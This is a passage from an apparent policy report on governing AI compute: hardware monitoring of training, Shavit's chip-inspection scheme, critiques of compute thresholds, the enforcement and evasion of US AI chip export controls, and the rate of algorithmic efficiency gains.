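Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a real GPU. A monitor that had learned what permitted work looked like flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day, but one alarm is too few to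 estimate a rate, and inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips. More seriously, an operator who runs training while the monitor is learning can make it miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

Both studies compared training with inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

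### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

A power meter may reveal that a cluster is training a model, but it can't reveal which model, or whether this week's training continues last month's. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find out. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments track each advanced AI chip from the factory to its owner and list it in a shared directory.
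2. A developer keeps a transcript of every training run, which includes the data in order, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The owner keeps this snapshot, and the firmware stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of it where the owner can't alter it.
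4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, confirm their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the hashes.
5. The developer produces the transcript behind each snapshot. On a sealed cluster that both sides trust, a program repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results closely match the saved weights.
6. The program checks whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on total compute or a ban on certain training data.

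The inspectors learn whether the developer passed, but they don't see its data or weights. The snapshots come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could briefly load compliant weights.

Inspectors would have to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a share q of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those chips has kept at least one snapshot with probability r. The chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss the run is roughly

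(1 − qr)^s.

If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95. If a company used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a month on a training run, inspectors would need to examine about 240 chips for a 90% chance of detecting the run. Shavit estimates that detecting any run of 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. This would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

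These odds are much better than the odds of eradicating a released model, because an inspector can expose a whole prohibited run by finding just one of the chips used in it.

The odds depend on the directory being complete, since inspectors would never sample a chip that wasn't in it. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The guarantee also covers only runs that reach twice the compute limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. Inspectors could fix this by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit.

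Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other scientific computing, so Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find a way to do so. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator could also evade the rules by doing forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then using the results in a large, declared training run.

### Which parts exist

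| Part of the scheme | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unique chip identities and signed firmware | Available on leading data-centre chips |
| Attestation of a chip's software | Available on the H100 and later Nvidia chips |
| Records of customers' chip use | Cloud companies keep them for business reasons |
| Firmware that records snapshots of weights | Proposal |
| Transcripts that are very hard to fake | Research; attacks defeated early methods |
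| Sealed clusters that rival governments trust | Proposal |
| International chip directory and inspectors | Proposal |

The available parts protect customers and chipmakers from attackers, but Shavit's inspectors would need chips that resist tampering by their owners, who can take them apart in private. Nvidia tried to restrict how customers used their chips in 2021, when it used firmware to slow down cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs. The company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that removed it on most of the others. Shavit expects well-equipped owners to be able to defeat a chip's security too, so the scheme includes physical inspections.

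Congress may soon require some kind of security mechanism on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, also in the December defence package, is meant to show whether chips have reached forbidden destinations. The version a House committee approved in March let officials choose periodic audits instead of new technology (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It didn't force chipmakers to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A chip could meet such a requirement without recording anything about the models it trained.

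If governments made an agreement before they trusted the monitoring, they would need a cruder method. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be fairly easy to check, but the chips' owners would lose all the income from running existing models.

### Surveillance and control over who gets chips

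In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the free-market think tank R Street, Thierer (2023) argues against controlling compute. He argues that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, and that governments investing heavily in computing power won't agree to restrict it. He also warns that enforcement could lead to mass surveillance and "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement, without reliably preventing a catastrophe.

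Thierer's main example of surveillance is a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for worldwide preventive policing, which goes much further than a threshold for large data centres. Shavit agrees that policing people's own computers would be unacceptable, and leaves consumer devices out of the scheme, so it can't catch anyone who trains a small model or runs a stolen one at home. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its training data.

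These replies are convincing while thresholds stay high, because nobody needs to watch private citizens to find 29,000 H100s. But if dangerous models come to need much less compute, governments will be under pressure to lower the thresholds, and monitoring that began with a few companies could spread to universities and small businesses. A government could also use on-chip records for other purposes, such as finding out who was training a model on banned political writing. The sealed cluster would protect a developer's secrets from inspectors, but not from a government that rewrote the rules the program checks.

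Thierer's doubts about cooperation apply mainly to caps and international agreements. They apply less to reporting thresholds, which the EU and California have enacted without requiring anyone to give up chips.

Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. The size of this risk depends on the kind of rule. Reporting thresholds mostly burden rich companies, because training costs rise in proportion to compute, and Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage. Limits on chips give officials much more power, because they determine which companies and countries can build advanced AI. The order against Fable 5 showed how freely an export office can use such power. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards, regular reviews of which technologies need controls, and advance restrictions only for risks serious enough to justify them. The AI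 Overwatch Act would let Congress block export licences that officials want to approve, but it wouldn't help buyers whom officials refuse.

### Whether compute tracks risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is a poor measure of a model's risk. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones, and a model can perform better by using more compute when it answers. Governments chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations without explaining why, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

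One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperforms. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the 6ND formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's point, since the model trained with less compute performed better. Both models were below the legal thresholds.

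Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk, but each link is loose. They defend compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which precautions the developer has to take. Such tests would measure risk better, but developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Developers also can't easily cut compute to stay under a threshold without making the model worse.

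Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later improvements usually took about 1% as much compute. But in July 2025, xAI indicated that Grok 4's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, had used about as much compute as the main run. California's decision to include later training now looks sensible.

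Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it could also exempt a model as dangerous as one covered a year earlier, only because competing models had grown.

Hooker's criticism is much more damaging to a cap on compute than to the European and Californian rules. A cap would stop harmless large models and allow dangerous small ones, with no further test to correct either mistake. The European and Californian rules use compute as a filter, which can correct the first mistake because testing would show that the large model was harmless, but not the second, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. Heim and Koessler would leave such models partly to other regulation, which may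 have to deal with them after release.

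## The enforcement record of AI chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how a rule on compute is enforced and evaded. When BIS tightened the restrictions in October 2023, it said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage. Of the five aims, this is the aim of slowing new development.

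### How a chip licence works and how people evade it

An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send chips above a certain computing power to China and other listed countries, or to a company headquartered in one of them. But until November 2026, exporters could in practice ship the same chips to most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, as long as they didn't know the chips would go on to China. Sellers mostly learn a chip's destination from the buyer, so evasion usually starts with a lie to the seller.

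A buyer can falsely claim to be the end user. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) describes charges that Singapore police announced in July 2026 against three companies in the Aperia group. Police allege that Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus, which make servers, that an Aperia company would use the servers itself.

Smugglers also use shell companies and false labels. In one American case, prosecutors say the defendants bought chips through a front company called Janford Realtor and falsified the shipping papers (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025). In another, smugglers sent chips to an American warehouse and replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN (TechRadar, *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*,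 2025). Their paperwork allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because officials underestimate how well such tricks work together.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether this covered renting chips to such a company. Many companies assumed it didn't, and South-East Asian countries that had bought few advanced chips soon ranked among the largest importers.

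### How many chips smugglers have moved

In 2023, before there was much AI chip smuggling, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that it could reach thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year. CNAS thought that ideally it would be limited to tens or hundreds. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably grown large enough to undermine the controls significantly. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

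That estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. The CNAS model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. But the highest figure for chips per seller is almost 60 times the lowest, so the true total could easily be several times higher or lower.

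Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds a second method. It adds up allegations of diversion from indictments and news reports, measured in H100-equivalents, which count a faster chip as more than one H100. The allegations from 2024 and 2025 total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The paper then lowers this figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

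The second adjustment, for smuggling that investigators and reporters missed, affects the estimate most. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and reporters noticed a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. If they noticed 10%, it is 1.3 million, and if they noticed 80%, it is about 160,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, but it comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling.

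This method gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and counting sellers gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either original range, mainly because the researchers averaged the two. The narrower range doesn't make me much more confident, since both methods draw on some of the same news reports.

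Even the low estimate would be a serious leak. The central estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China, enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at 29,000 H100s each, if one developer could collect the chips in one place. But many of the chips went to scattered buyers in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

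By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Four of the better-documented cases, including the one in Singapore, vary widely in size.

| Case | Quantity | Stage in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s in the scheme; 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | The owner admitted guilt; prosecutors charged two others |
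| Janford Realtor | At least 50 H200s, plus batches of other chips | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Supermicro employees and associates | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company, $510 million of which the indictment explicitly says reached China | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 chips, by Epoch AI's count | Fraud charges announced in July 2026 |

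The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea deal are about 0.3% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The Supermicro case and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has not been charged, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's tally. If both sets of allegations were badly exaggerated, the estimate based on diversion would fall sharply, but the estimate based on sellers would not.

Policy changes have also made the record harder to interpret. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and the *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over roughly the next three months. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers just as prosecutors were announcing the Hao Global case, which involved H200s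 (PC Gamer, *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*).

Licensing can affect China's access to AI chips more than smuggling does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is probably more than smugglers had moved in two years, and even perfect enforcement of the licence rule would have allowed these sales. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

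### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that the company began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Within two years Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region. Trade records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* show that a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026.

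The main reason for suspicion is that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in China, but they might also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion.

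Commerce officials had been investigating since 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June they inspected a Megaspeed site with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang, whom they identified as its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The sister company kept buying for longer, though other firms also sell servers with Nvidia chips. The Justice Department later took over the case. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

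The case became a scandal on 29 October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). China called the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. These events are not evidence of where the missing chips went.

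Bloomberg reported on 13 November, citing documents, that a Chinese company founded by Alice Huang obtained smuggled Nvidia chips, which ended up in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed. A person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that some of the servers had first been sold to Aperia. Mohan notes that the opening of the report doesn't say how the chips got to China or whether Huang had any part in getting them there.

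Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. It also said that Malaysian inspectors had found nothing illegal. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that routine visits did not clear anyone, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The ministry announced no finding against the company. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export powerful American AI chips since July 2025, and its customs officers are checking whether any chips left the country without one. Singapore police are examining whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere.

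On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the notice as citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is not a finding that they smuggled anything. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex was one of the seven, called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

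Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, said the listing had no effect because it left out a provision that covers foreign-made chips, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He may be overstating this, because four days earlier a separate rule had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to the three countries where the seven firms are based. The criticism of the delay is stronger. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, reportedly to avoid tension with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

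### The rule on rented chips

Apex could rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. It had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in South-East Asia, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such arrangements. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits on shipping chips.

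Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

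TPP stands for total processing performance. To calculate it, BIS takes a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by the number of bits in the numbers the chip is working with. An H100 has a peak of 989.5 trillion operations with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The aggregate is the sum of all the chips' figures. A data centre passes 12 million with 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

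This is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. If 750 H100s average 40% of their peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (750 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 3.4 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 390 days. A run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. But the same chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in under four months. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train the largest models on one rented cluster, while leaving room for smaller models, fine-tuning and a good deal of inference.

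The threshold applies to the computing capacity a customer has at any one time, regardless of how long they use it. A customer who rents 3,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, but one who rents 750 for a year does not, despite doing about 90 times as much computing. To stop companies from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the rule combines the capacity of data centres that share workloads over a network.

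The customer checks require a chip supplier to obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who its own customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The duty also continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their operator starts renting them to Chinese companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when an operator uses the chips to train or supply models for such companies.

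These checks would make it harder to tell a lie like the one alleged against Aperia, but smugglers could instead rely on a lie by the next customer in the chain, such as a Singapore start-up that hides its Chinese owner. Data centre operators at least see how many chips each customer uses and who pays for them, which a server maker doesn't see after a sale.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier files reports.

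The rule also has some large exemptions. It doesn't cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts (The Vanguard USA, 2026), so an operator might describe a cluster as a recommender system when its customer is really training a language model. It also excludes data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent them.

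It is too early to know how well these controls work. Morrison Foerster say data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS can do little directly to a Malaysian data centre that ignores the deadline, but it can cut off the supply of new chips, and few such businesses could compete for long with old ones. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already banned exports to data centres used mainly by Chinese companies. If so, many past deals were illegal, but Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable.

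### Tracking where chips are

A tracking system could have shown much earlier whether Megaspeed's chips were missing. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a request that it can reply to only by using a secret key stored inside it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. For a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply but couldn't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody extracts the key.

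A smuggler could keep a chip offline so that it doesn't reply to location checks. Officials then wouldn't know where the chip was, but they would know which customer to visit. Tracking would do nothing about chips already in China. It also wouldn't detect remote access, since a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia without the chip leaving its permitted location.

According to Eastland, the latest version of the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This is stricter than the March version, which a House committee passed 42–0, but the department could perhaps still require only regular stock counts. The bill isn't yet law, and the March version gave the department a year to write its reporting rules. If that provision survives, little may change before the end of 2027.

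Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, three days before senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits. This weakens the feasibility objection, though nobody has yet shown how the software performs when a chip's owner tries to falsify its reports.

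Paying informers might cost less than new technology. A bill the Senate passed in May would give people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $100 million fine, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million, which might tempt an employee who knew that a warehouse was changing the labels.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

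Evidence of the controls' effect is indirect, because nobody can observe China with unlimited access to American chips. The most persuasive evidence may be the price of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI notes can sell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price, without Nvidia's support or repairs. Buyers wouldn't pay that if they could get an equally good chip from Huawei. The controls evidently make computing more expensive in China, though a developer with enough money can absorb the cost.

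CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites DeepSeek's chief executive as saying the controls are the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. His statement is useful because he has no obvious reason to praise American policy, although a company might exaggerate a shortage to get help from its government. CAIS Action Fund adds that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, when demand in China for the H20 alone was about 1.8 million. The production figure will go out of date as Huawei expands.

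Epoch AI put Chinese training runs at no more than about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which also fits a shortage of chips. But Chinese developers might have trained smaller models anyway, because they had less money or had found more efficient methods. Chinese models also seem to lag much less in performance than in computing power, since American evaluators put GLM-5.2 only about six months behind. So the controls may have delayed Chinese developers by months, but I don't see how the published models could show a delay of years. Distillation and remote access may also have helped Chinese developers keep up.

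Critics say the controls will backfire by creating a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but his argument is plausible because a Chinese chipmaker that can't match Nvidia has a better chance of finding customers when Nvidia can't sell to them. It can then spend the revenue on improving its next chip.

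Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and has kept pushing for one when Washington relaxed its export controls, which weakens the argument that the controls spur Chinese chipmaking. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it reportedly planned to limit the H200 as well. If the Chinese government is going to protect its chipmakers anyway, lifting the controls would give Chinese AI developers better chips for a while but might not remove the pressure to replace them. The controls on chipmaking equipment also hold Chinese chipmakers back, because even with more customers they can't produce the best chips without the best machines. The controls may therefore slow Chinese AI developers this decade and help their chip suppliers in the next.

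### A missing chip and a leaked file

Officials have had difficulty detecting diverted chips. If Epoch AI's central assumption is right, about three-quarters of smuggling goes undetected, which is worse than hosting companies' record of removing reported Cobalt Strike servers. Chip controls still have an advantage over controls on files because each failure does limited damage.

If smugglers try to divert 100,000 chips and officials stop 60% of them, buyers get 40,000 chips, and anyone who wants more has to buy and smuggle them. If officials instead stop 60% of 100,000 people who try to copy a forbidden model, the other 40,000 each have the whole model, and any one of them can give it to the 60,000 who failed.

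An inventory can also show that physical goods are missing. Investigators became suspicious of Megaspeed partly because they could compare the chips it had imported with the chips on its premises. An inventory would not reveal the theft of model weights, because the developer would still have its copy.

Some of this advantage disappears once the chips are in use. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP requires 29,000 H100s, about 4% of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have already moved. If officials had stopped nine-tenths of that trade, they would have greatly reduced China's total computing power, but one well-organised buyer could still have gathered enough chips for such a run. If that buyer then published the model's weights, anyone could copy the model.

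## Cheaper training and its effect on compute thresholds

A training run of 10^26 FLOP will always take 29,000 H100s about 100 days, but a run of that size produces a better model every year. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so developers need less compute to reach any given level of ability. A legal threshold stays at the same number of operations until somebody changes it, so these gains in algorithmic efficiency gradually allow developers to train models below the threshold with abilities that once required a run above it.

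Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run above the threshold, while better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from a run below it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year and still miss more of the capable ones. Together, the two trends cut training costs very quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

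### How quickly a threshold loses reach

Suppose the compute for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. If the capability first takes C₀ operations, it will drop below a threshold T after

log(C₀ / T) ÷ log(g) years.

A tenfold fall takes log(10) ÷ log(g) years. The last two columns of this table start from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in compute (g) | Tenfold fall | From 5 × 10^26 to California's 10^26 | From 5 × 10^26 to the EU's 10^25 |
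|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 years |

If the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls at the slowest rate, a legislature has time to amend the law, but at the fastest rate it could fall below California's threshold within five months of the capability's first appearance.

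### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the lowest rate. It covers 2012–2023 and only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

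Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

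Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it change the result a great deal. The first two Llama generations give yearly factors of about 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The estimate is based on 12 models from one company, which isn't enough to establish the yearly factor.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of capability, the paper measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year. An average that weighted the levels by the analyst's judgment was about 60-fold.

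These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures include gains from distillation and from training after pre-training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to relate a model's ability to its own training run. MIRI's measure is more relevant to a regulator worried about imitators, who can use every shortcut, but its method is prone to error. If the first developer to reach some level of ability wasted compute, the next will look very efficient by comparison, and a single underestimate of a model's compute can determine the whole trend. MIRI expects an overall gain of 20 times in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, a range too wide to give a legislator much to plan on.

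The steady yearly rate may be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small language model one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute. They estimate that two changes account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains they could explain: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more at larger scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

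If that is right, developers with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest, and compute thresholds lose coverage of their models more slowly. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. They also studied pre-training, while much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

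### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the EU's threshold. The first model to pass that threshold had been OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In 21 months, then, the compute needed for GPT-4's level had fallen by a factor of at least six, or about 2.8 a year.

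The pattern has continued, as these figures from Epoch AI show.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
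| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with roughly 1% of the compute. Grok 4 is far above California's compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's. The comparison probably exaggerates the role of algorithms, because xAI may have used more compute than it needed and the scores reflect only the abilities tested. Even so, a law that relied on compute alone would treat two models with similar scores very differently.

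Developers have mostly used these gains to build better models rather than to stay below a threshold. Even in China, the largest training runs had passed the EU's threshold by October 2026. The most capable new models are therefore still likely to be covered, while models that only match last year's best may not be. How serious this gap is depends on the danger. GPT-4's abilities worry few people now, partly because defenders have better models too. An ability to help design a pandemic virus, however, would be just as dangerous two years after it first appeared.

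### Distillation

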